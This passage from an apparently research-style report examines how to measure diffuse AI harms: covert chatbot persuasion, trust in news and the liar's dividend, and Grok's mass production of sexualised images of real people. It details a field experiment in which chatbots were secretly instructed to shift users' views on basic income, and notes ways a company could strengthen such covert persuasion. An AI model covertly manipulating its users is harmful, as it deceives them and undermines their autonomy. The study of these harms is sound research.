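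Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it assesses manipulation under its compliance framework and studies societal impacts, such as discrimination, separately. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems. Anthropic's work on societal impacts partly answers her objection, but a finding that Claude was slowly eroding trust in news would not trigger any specific safeguard under the main policy, because none of the policy's thresholds covers that harm.

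In 2025, Anthropic published a broader framework that is closer to the subject of this report. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, it covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy. Its factors include how long a harm lasts, how many people it affects, causality and "technology contribution". For the rejected job applicant, this would presumably mean asking whether she would otherwise have received an offer and how much of the decision was due to the software. These are the right questions for counterfactual harm, but the list does not provide a baseline or a way to estimate the answers.

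### Why greater ability is not the same as greater loss

An uplift trial could in principle cover less catastrophic misuse, such as writing fake product reviews. Suppose AI-written reviews fool readers as often as human-written ones but take a tenth of the time. Scoring the quality of a single review would show no uplift, while counting convincing reviews per hour would show a ratio of 10. Careful scoring can therefore capture time savings, which often matter more for diffuse harm than gains in quality.

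But neither trial measures what happens to readers and honest sellers. That depends on several other factors:

loss to others = misusers × attempts each × share that succeed × loss per success

The trial can help estimate the second and third factors. It does not measure how many people will start writing fake reviews once it becomes easy, how many reviews the website will remove, or what a deceived buyer loses. The loss per success also isn't constant. A few fakes may harm only the buyers they deceive, while a large number may lead people to ignore all reviews, including honest ones. A trial with 50 participants can't reproduce that volume.

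A field experiment can measure a real-world response without measuring the harm. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. But the people harmed would be real constituents whose letters then counted for less, and the reply rate does not measure their loss.

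Some diffuse harms involve no misuser whose ability a trial could test. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as a fake doesn't need to use AI, so giving the politician a model would produce no uplift. An employer with faulty screening software may be trying to hire fairly. The relevant comparison for these harms is between two states of public belief or two hiring processes, and the size of the harm depends little on anyone's skill at causing it.

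Developers can reply that before release they can test only ability, because there are no victims to survey yet and the eventual losses depend on users, websites and governments as well as on the model. Goldstein and Sastry note that the most informative field experiments, such as giving a new model to a Russian propaganda agency, would need the cooperation of bad actors and would be unethical. An uplift trial can use consenting volunteers, and the developer can still change or withhold the model afterwards. The result also has some predictive value for harm that requires a misuser. If a model makes misuse no better, faster, cheaper or easier than it was before generative AI, it is unlikely to add much to other people's losses.

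That is a good reason to test ability first, but before release developers can also give what the first group produces to a second group of volunteers and measure how they respond. Goldstein and Sastry suggest one safe version, in which a company includes AI-written messages in the phishing exercises it already runs for staff. Persuasion trials also measure how recipients respond. Such designs can estimate the effect of one message or conversation, but not the combined effect of millions.

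To measure effects at scale, a developer would have to wait until release. It could introduce a feature in some randomly chosen regions before others and survey people in both groups of regions, including those who never use the feature. Randomising regions instead of individual users would capture some of the effects on non-users, such as readers who stop trusting reviews. The trial would need many regions for a precise estimate, and would underestimate the harm if fakes spread to regions that don't yet have the feature.

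## Eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion: from a strong effect to a small one

Most persuasion trials are survey experiments. Researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then compare their opinions with those of people who chatted about something else. These experiments find large effects, but they don't show what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to favour one side while people used it for recipes and spreadsheets. The harm would be diffuse, and it would be counterfactual because no user could tell what they would otherwise have believed.

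Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A crude version had already occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

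The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and voice, similar to commercial chatbots. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

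The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three arms. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on one policy. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy during the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

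The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The chatbot had instructions to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. Supporters of UBI got arguments against it, opponents got arguments for it, and neutral participants were randomly assigned one side.

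The final survey asked people how much they agreed that the government should provide a UBI, that it should pay all adult citizens about $1,500 a month, and that every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on. The researchers put the three answers on a common scale and averaged them, so a positive number meant movement towards the side the chatbot had argued for.

### A tenfold difference

After eight weeks of covert persuasion, participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations compared with those of everyone who had used the unmodified chatbot. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The researchers call the effect statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the intended direction. The evidence for any effect is thin. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no upward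 trend.

One overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.41. That is about ten times as much.

To express this in votes, Velez and colleagues treated support for the $1,500 payment as a vote for a ballot proposal. Covert argument shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point towards the side argued (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the overt conversation shifted it by 21. By the usual formula, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift was about 4 points or more, so its results can't distinguish a harmless instruction from one that would decide a close referendum.

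### How much of the gap exposure explains

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to the treatment, whether or not the person received it. The average includes people whose chatbot never mentioned UBI. Excluding them would bring back confounding, because people who talk to a chatbot about money and jobs may differ from those who don't.

Many treated participants never saw UBI mentioned. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks just a third of them had encountered it. The researchers had expected nearly all of them to see it, so they added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, in all three arms. By the end, 60% of the treated group had seen UBI mentioned at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11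 weeks.

Dividing by the share exposed gives the effect per exposed person:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on the 40% whose chatbot never mentioned UBI, and that the unmodified chatbot hardly ever raised it. Both are plausible, although the instruction could have slanted the chatbot's answers about taxes or jobs even when it didn't name UBI. The researchers' own estimate is 0.068. They divided by 51 percentage points, the increase in the share of people with whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. Their figure also assumes that mentioning UBI without arguing that side changed nobody's mind.

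On either calculation, exposure explains only part of the gap. If exposure were the only difference, 60% of people would have moved by 0.36, for an average of 0.22, which is more than six times the trial's result.

### What survey experiments estimate

Survey experiments suggest where some of the remaining gap comes from. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued for positions on 707 issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models moved opinion more than any of the groups of human persuaders tested, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared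 chatbots with video messages and campaign advertisements.

| Survey experiment | Participants | Measure | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first study | 5,198 | Share supporting in-state tuition rates for undocumented immigrants | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 | Average agreement from 0 to 100 | 9.4 points on average, 15.9 for the most persuasive set-up | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
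| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 2,782 followed up | Average agreement from 0 to 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

The points in the table don't all measure the same thing. A 13-point rise in the share of supporters means 13 more people in 100 back the policy, while a 13-point rise in average agreement could come from everyone agreeing slightly more.

Newer models are also more persuasive. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed advertisements. Chatbots can shift stated voting intentions. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) describes experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which participants knew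 the AI would try to persuade them. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate.

All these designs estimate how a persuasive conversation affects people who have agreed to take part in one, usually within minutes of the conversation. The covert arm of the field experiment estimates how a hidden instruction affects everyone who uses the product, including those who never encounter the topic. For those who do, the estimate is made days or weeks later.

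That delay could explain as much of the gap as exposure does. If the overt UBI effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 19-model study, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.13–0.15 within a month, roughly twice the 0.068 per person reached. The field experiment also suggests that delay matters. About a quarter of those who answered the final survey had had a conversation with an opening to bring up UBI in the previous 24 hours, and among them the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14. Both estimates are uncertain, because the first uses a rate of fading from another experiment and the second relies on a group that was not randomly selected.

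Length may explain much of the rest. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. In the comparison with human experts, unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than coached debaters. This suggests that length matters because one or two passing sentences can't deliver that much information.

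Repeating the message might compensate, but the trial's evidence on this is unclear. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. However, the interval on this comparison is wide enough to include a doubling of the effect with greater exposure.

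### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues had themselves named voluntary engagement as a critical bottleneck. Tappin (2025) argues more generally, in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

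Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for advertisements. But the advertising figure is based on a real-world effect of 1% of the survey effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while the chatbot figure is based on the full measured effect. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

A company would also risk annoying its customers. People in the covert arm rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. Their actual use did not measurably fall, but they were paid to use it, so this is weak evidence of what paying customers would do.

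The reassuring conclusion may not hold if the instruction is less restrained. A company could have its chatbot argue more often or at greater length, though this would raise the risk of detection. It could also train a model to persuade, which added 2.3 points to the effect of open models in the 19-model study. UBI was also only one topic. Opinions on abortion or immigration would probably be harder to change, but voters may know even less about an obscure ballot measure or a local candidate, which could make them easier to persuade.

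Covert persuasion also worked better when the topic was certain to come up. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot covertly defended social media's effects on mental health to half of them and gave the others a balanced account. The covert version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later, but the effect was no longer detectable about nine weeks after the chatbot's covert instruction ended. The pilot was not preregistered, but it suggests that a biased answer to a user's question could shift opinion much more than a passing remark.

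Such questions are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections and voting. But Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that people seek more political information as elections approach, so an eight-week average could miss the period when exposure matters most.

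The trial was also too short to show whether small shifts fade or accumulate over years of use. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

The UBI trial also did not measure what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people and real petitions. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, but with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. The UBI chatbot argued against each participant's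 existing view, so the trial could not have detected whether a chatbot can get sympathisers to act.

Even a small change of opinion could matter in a close vote. Suppose 4 million of 10 million voters use a chatbot that covertly promotes a ballot measure, and one in a hundred of them switches from no to yes. Those 40,000 switches change the margin by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points, enough to reverse a defeat by 50.3% to 49.7%. The trial's estimate is too imprecise to predict or rule out such a shift.

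Finally, the UBI scale misses harms that a chatbot can do without changing anyone's position on a policy. In the most persuasive set-up in the 19-model study, 30% of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A user might still oppose UBI but come away with a false belief about it or less trust in the news. Many people would also object to covert manipulation even if it failed.

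The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that the effect of one overt conversation applies to every user of a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence that a determined company could do little harm, because it tested only one cautious instruction on one topic.

### What a developer's persuasion test should report

Developers' persuasion tests have often measured something narrower. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating o1's persuasion risk mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, because such impressions rarely match actual changes of opinion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a better measure, the change in opinion over several rounds of dialogue, but in some of its experiments the "voter" is another language model. Even good tests of this kind only cover what happens once a conversation is under way.

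A developer should therefore also report exposure, meaning the share of conversations in which the subject comes up and the share of users it reaches over a stated period. It can estimate both from its own logs. In 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers write fixed questions and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. This method could count conversations that include political topics or one-sided answers.

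Exposure estimates need to come from ordinary use. Before the UBI trial, Velez and colleagues replayed opening messages from participants' earlier conversations, and the chatbot raised UBI in 23–30% of the replays. In the trial, it did so in 3.4% of conversations. The earlier conversations included paid tasks about economics and politics, which may explain some of the difference. A developer that relied on a similar replay test could have overestimated exposure by a factor of roughly seven to nine.

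The report should give the average effect on everyone assigned to the persuasive version (the intention-to-treat effect), with its interval, alongside the effect per conversation. Only the effect per conversation should be multiplied by exposure when calculating the product of reach, exposure and effect, because the intention-to-treat effect already includes exposure.

The test should also follow people for at least a month, since an effect measured within minutes can mostly disappear. It should record actions as well as opinions, include people who already agree with the chatbot, and check whether the chatbot's claims are accurate. The baseline also matters because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the net effect depends on what the AI conversation displaces. If the conversation replaces a misleading advertisement, the user may end up better informed.

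Logs don't record opinions or votes, so developers would need to recruit consenting users and survey them, as Velez and colleagues did. But people who know they may meet persuasive messages could be more wary than ordinary customers. Checking the chatbot's answers avoids this problem. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes measuring political bias in Claude's responses. Outsiders could run similar checks regularly and notice if a chatbot began to favour one side, though they could not tell how many people it had persuaded.

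## Trust in news and false claims of fakery

Researchers usually measure trust in news by asking people how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust the media". If the average falls after people learn what AI can fake, they haven't necessarily been harmed. The average falls when readers stop believing an accurate newspaper, which leaves them worse off, but also when they stop believing a website full of invented stories, which leaves them better off.

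Observing behaviour doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) studied how readers react when a news outlet discloses its use of AI. Participants could spend a limited number of tokens to see the source behind an article. The researchers treated checking the source as a sign of lower trust, but a careful reader who trusts the outlet might also check.

### Separating judgement from suspicion

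Signal detection theory offers a way round the problem. Researchers show people items that they know to be genuine or fake, and record two rates: the share of fakes that people call fake (H) and the share of genuine items that people wrongly call fake (F). They then convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a normal curve, where 50% is zero and 84% is about 1. This gives two measures:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

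bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person can't tell genuine items from fakes. A negative c means they lean towards answering "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards answering "genuine". The table shows four hypothetical readers, who each judge equal numbers of genuine and fake items.

| Reader | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | All items believed | d′ | c |
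|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sharper | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.7 | 0 |
| More suspicious | 84% | 48% | 34% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sharper and more suspicious | 92% | 40% | 34% | 1.7 | −0.6 |

A general trust score is most like the column for all items believed. It wouldn't show the second reader's improvement, and it would look the same for the third reader, who has only become more suspicious, as for the fourth, who has also learned something.

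The share of fake items also affects accuracy. In this test, where half the items are fake, the fourth reader judges 76% correctly, up from 70% at the starting point. But if 95% of the news they normally see is genuine, their accuracy there falls from 70% to about 62%, because they now reject more true stories. A test with half fake items can therefore make suspicion look more useful than it is in everyday life.

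### Lessons about AI that raised disbelief

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how to make political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Its example was a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, and said whether each event had happened.

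People who watched the disinformation video called more items fake than those who watched nothing. The odds ratio was 1.16, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 54%. There was no sign that the effect was limited to fakes. The two groups were about equally able to tell fake items from real ones, with an average d′ of 0.14 after the video and 0.12 without it, both little better than guessing.

The increase in "fake" answers is uncertain. It was significant in an analysis that treated some 7,000 ratings as independent, but each person gave eight ratings, so this analysis tends to overstate precision. When Tulin and colleagues calculated c for each person, it averaged −0.22 after the disinformation video and −0.07 without one, but the difference between the three groups was not significant. By the usual formula, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.3 in d′, so it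 could also have missed a modest improvement in discrimination.

The video may not have helped because it warned people about fakes without teaching them how to spot one. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on how to spot deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened, made Americans better at detecting them. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that some lessons improved discernment among 1,200 Americans by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images.

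Tests of such lessons should measure belief in true content as carefully as belief in fakes. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) did this with an equivalence test, which showed that a written briefing changed people's belief in true content by less than a set amount. However, the briefing's average benefit to human readers was not statistically significant.

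### A newspaper that gained readers as trust fell

None of these experiments shows what people do after they become more suspicious. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) studied this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, working with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of website visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz, and about 17,200 people took it.

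Each reader got one of two versions of a quiz at random. In the treatment version, readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated, and tried to identify the AI image. In the control version, they saw pairs of real photographs and said which countries the photographs came from. These were the real photographs from the treatment version and the originals that the researchers had altered to make the AI images. Each question in the AI quiz had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% correct. Readers got 28% correct, compared with 88% in the control quiz.

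The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and reduced trust in news by 0.1, including trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital pages rose by 2.5% in the days after the quiz. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, equivalent to about a third fewer cancellations.

In slides for a July 2026 conference, Campante and colleagues (2026) reported that trust in the newspaper fell by only 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to about two readers in a hundred moving down one point. They put the overall fall in trust at 0.05 standard deviations, half the earlier figure, although the combined index in their appendix still implies about 0.09. Readers' stated willingness to pay did not change.

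The behavioural results come from about 6,000 people whose accounts the researchers could track. In the first three days, the AI quiz added 0.11 visits a day to an average of 4.7. The effect was no longer significant in days 6–10 and kept shrinking after that. The retention effect amounts to roughly 35 more subscribers staying, out of about 3,100 in the treatment group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The trial's public registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), lists browsing and subscriptions as main outcomes but does not specify the periods over which to measure them, so the choice of three days or five months may have affected how strong the results look.

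A secondary survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect on concern or on trust in any outlet. Its estimate for concern was precise enough to rule out a lasting effect of 0.3 standard deviations in that group. But respondents rated the Süddeutsche Zeitung 2.997 out of 3 on average, so they were unusually loyal even for its readers.

A larger trial could settle whether the effect on subscriptions is real. Campante and colleagues registered it in 2025 as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*. They planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups and email one group an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another an ordinary article, and the third nothing. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and the July 2026 slides don't report any. With 50,000 people per group, the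 trial could detect a change in five-month retention as small as about 0.35 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 in the first trial. However, many subscribers probably never opened the email, which would reduce the average effect of sending it.

### Why trust and behaviour moved apart

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers compare outlets. AI fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage by checking what it publishes. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 stories in 100 wrong and a social media feed gets 10 wrong. If fakes raise those figures to 3 and 20, readers are right to trust the newspaper less, but they have more reason to read it instead of the feed. Survey questions about trust measure the newspaper's perceived reliability, while visits depend on how it compares with the alternatives.

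The trust scores support this explanation only weakly. Trust in Instagram and the tabloid *Bild* fell by more than twice as many points as trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which fits the model. But the falls were all similar relative to the ordinary spread of answers. The newspaper also supplied the quiz, so some readers may have returned because they found it useful or enjoyable. Excluding visits to survey pages made no difference, which counts against the simplest version of that idea.

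The difficulty of the AI quiz could also explain the result, since any hard quiz might send people back to the news. Control readers who found their quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the researchers did not randomise difficulty.

Readers of one respected newspaper may also react differently from other people. About 94% of participants already subscribed, half were over 60, and all had chosen to take a quiz. The increase in visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits did not change. Someone who trusts no newspaper could respond to the lesson by giving up on news, which this trial would not show. The trial also tracked only the Süddeutsche Zeitung's pages, so it can't show whether readers were better informed overall or had just switched from another outlet.

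Evidence from a broader group is less encouraging for publishers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, but the direction of the effect depended on whether readers recognised the image as AI. The experiment did not randomise recognition, so readers who recognised the AI image may have differed from the others in other ways.

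The Süddeutsche Zeitung trial shows that evaluations can't use a fall in stated trust as a measure of lost readers. Research on self-censorship can have a similar problem, because people's reports of what they avoid may not match their web traffic.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about genuine evidence can help people whom that evidence would embarrass, such as a politician who dismisses a real recording as a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

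Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the tactic works in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

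When people had read about the scandal, the two claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The claims worked even on supporters of the opposing party. They mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in one of the two video experiments, but there was no significant effect in the other three comparisons.

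Support could rise without people believing the denial. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last experiment used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share of people who believed this fell from 44% to about 35%. In one experiment, adding a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain in support, although that gain was small.

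Schiff and colleagues found no significant fall in general trust in the media when they compared the false claims with silence. In the remaining experiment, which compared them with an apology, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claims. These results need not conflict, because the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. The measured harm therefore depends on whether the baseline is a politician who stays silent or one who admits the truth.

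The experiments also don't show how much of the dividend is due to AI. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and a simple denial did nearly as well as a claim of misinformation. The difference in support, 0.06 standard deviations, was not significant. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to vary awareness of fakes as well as the politician's response:

dividend due to awareness of AI = effect of the false claim among people reminded of deepfakes − its effect among people not reminded

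If the false claim raised support by 0.20 standard deviations in the first group and 0.15 in the second, the reminder would account for 0.05. This figure would probably underestimate AI's total contribution, because most people already know about deepfakes.

### A result that differs for video

A smaller experiment at the University of Würzburg did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in early 2024 a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

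Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology. The difference is roughly one standard deviation, around five times the effects Schiff and colleagues found for text. When asked whether the video was manipulated, participants gave an average answer of 4.7 after the claim and 3.7 after the apology, on a scale where 4 meant undecided.

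The study had no control group in which the politician stayed silent, so it is hard to tell whether the claim helped the politician or the apology hurt by confirming the drunkenness. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings, which suggests that other factors were also involved. Even that estimate assumes that nothing else explains the link between this belief and the leadership ratings.

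The choice of baseline probably does not explain the whole gap, because false claims about text scandals beat an apology by only 0.10 standard deviations in the American experiments. The scandals also differed. Apparent drunkenness bears directly on fitness to lead, and editing a clip to slur someone's speech may seem easier than fabricating a whole remark. Grohmann and colleagues add that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, which may have made them more believable. The German participants were unlikely to know the politicians and had no party loyalty to them.

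Timing could also matter. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first American experiment to 8% in the fourth, nearly two years later. The Würzburg experiment took place over a year after that. If growing awareness explains the difference in results, the reassuring American result for video may already be out of date. But most of the German participants were students recruited online, and the studies differed in too many other ways to separate the causes. A better test would show the same videos to a representative sample each year, followed by silence, an apology or a deepfake claim.

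Grohmann and colleagues also found no significant effect on trust in the media. Their trial had 182 participants and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, so its result is compatible with the fall of 0.12 relative to an apology in the American study.

### What would show long-run erosion

All of these experiments measure the effect of a single lesson, quiz or denial. The larger fear is that years of fakes and false denials will leave people unwilling to believe anything. These experiments don't show whether that will happen, because the effect of one exposure could fade, as it does in most AI persuasion experiments, or build up with repetition.

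The most direct evidence would come from a panel that asks the same people every few months to judge new items, some genuine and some fake. As fakes improve, d′ will fall even if people are as careful as ever, so the share of genuine items that people reject would be more useful to track. A rise would show that trust is eroding but not why, since politicians' attacks on journalists or a newspaper's own mistakes could have the same effect. To test the effect of warnings about AI fakes, researchers could send them regularly to a random subset of the panel for a year. Tulin and colleagues suggest using donated browsing data to reconstruct how often people have seen such warnings.

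The panel should also record what people read, pay for and check. Online comments are a poor substitute for these records. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to an AI-generated recording that purported to show Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI, and the distrust mainly followed people's politics. These commenters were right that the post was false, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject a genuine recording. Researchers who counted only comments calling a post AI-generated would miss most of the disbelief, but if they counted all of it, they would attribute long-standing partisan distrust to AI.

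Courts are a promising place to measure false claims of fakery because they keep records of challenges to evidence and often rule on them. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The claim can help the defence even if the judges eventually reject it. Researchers could count how often lawyers challenge recordings as AI-generated, how often the court finds those recordings genuine, and how much time and money each challenge takes. Suppose lawyers challenged 2% of recordings in one year and 6% five years later, and courts found 90% of the challenged recordings genuine in both years. Unfounded challenges would have risen from 1.8% of recordings to 5.4%. But court records would still omit genuine videos that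 prosecutors never submitted because they expected a fight over authenticity.

### What developers can observe

A developer can see how often users ask its chatbot whether a picture or recording is real, and can measure how well the chatbot answers with the same signal detection test used for people. A chatbot that often calls genuine footage fake would itself add to false claims of fakery. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, prompting two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to consider accuracy made them slightly less likely to accept true content as true. Developers could check for this side effect before release.

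A developer that puts a hidden mark in everything its image generator makes can also help to identify that generator's fakes. The mark is less helpful to someone with a genuine recording, because its absence shows only that this generator probably didn't make the recording, and another company's model might have.

Developers can't see most of the liar's dividend in their own data, because the voters who accept a denial may never ask a chatbot about it. To measure it, a developer would need to work with news outlets, as Campante and colleagues did, and survey both users and non-users of its products.

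## Sexualised images made with Grok: what a count shows and omits

Researchers can count sexualised images on a public website, but not the true recordings that voters have stopped believing. In late December 2025, the social network X added a feature for altering photographs of real people with its chatbot, Grok. Users typed a request, often under someone else's post, and Grok publicly replied with the new picture. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X and makes Grok, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress real people surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted over 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

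On 8 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Other users could still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). On 14 January X also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already begun investigations, and the European Union followed on 26 January.

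### The duty to assess systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Platforms must assess these risks every year and before launching any feature with a critical impact on them. This duty applies before anyone is hurt and can cover many small harms together, unlike laws that require reports of single incidents.

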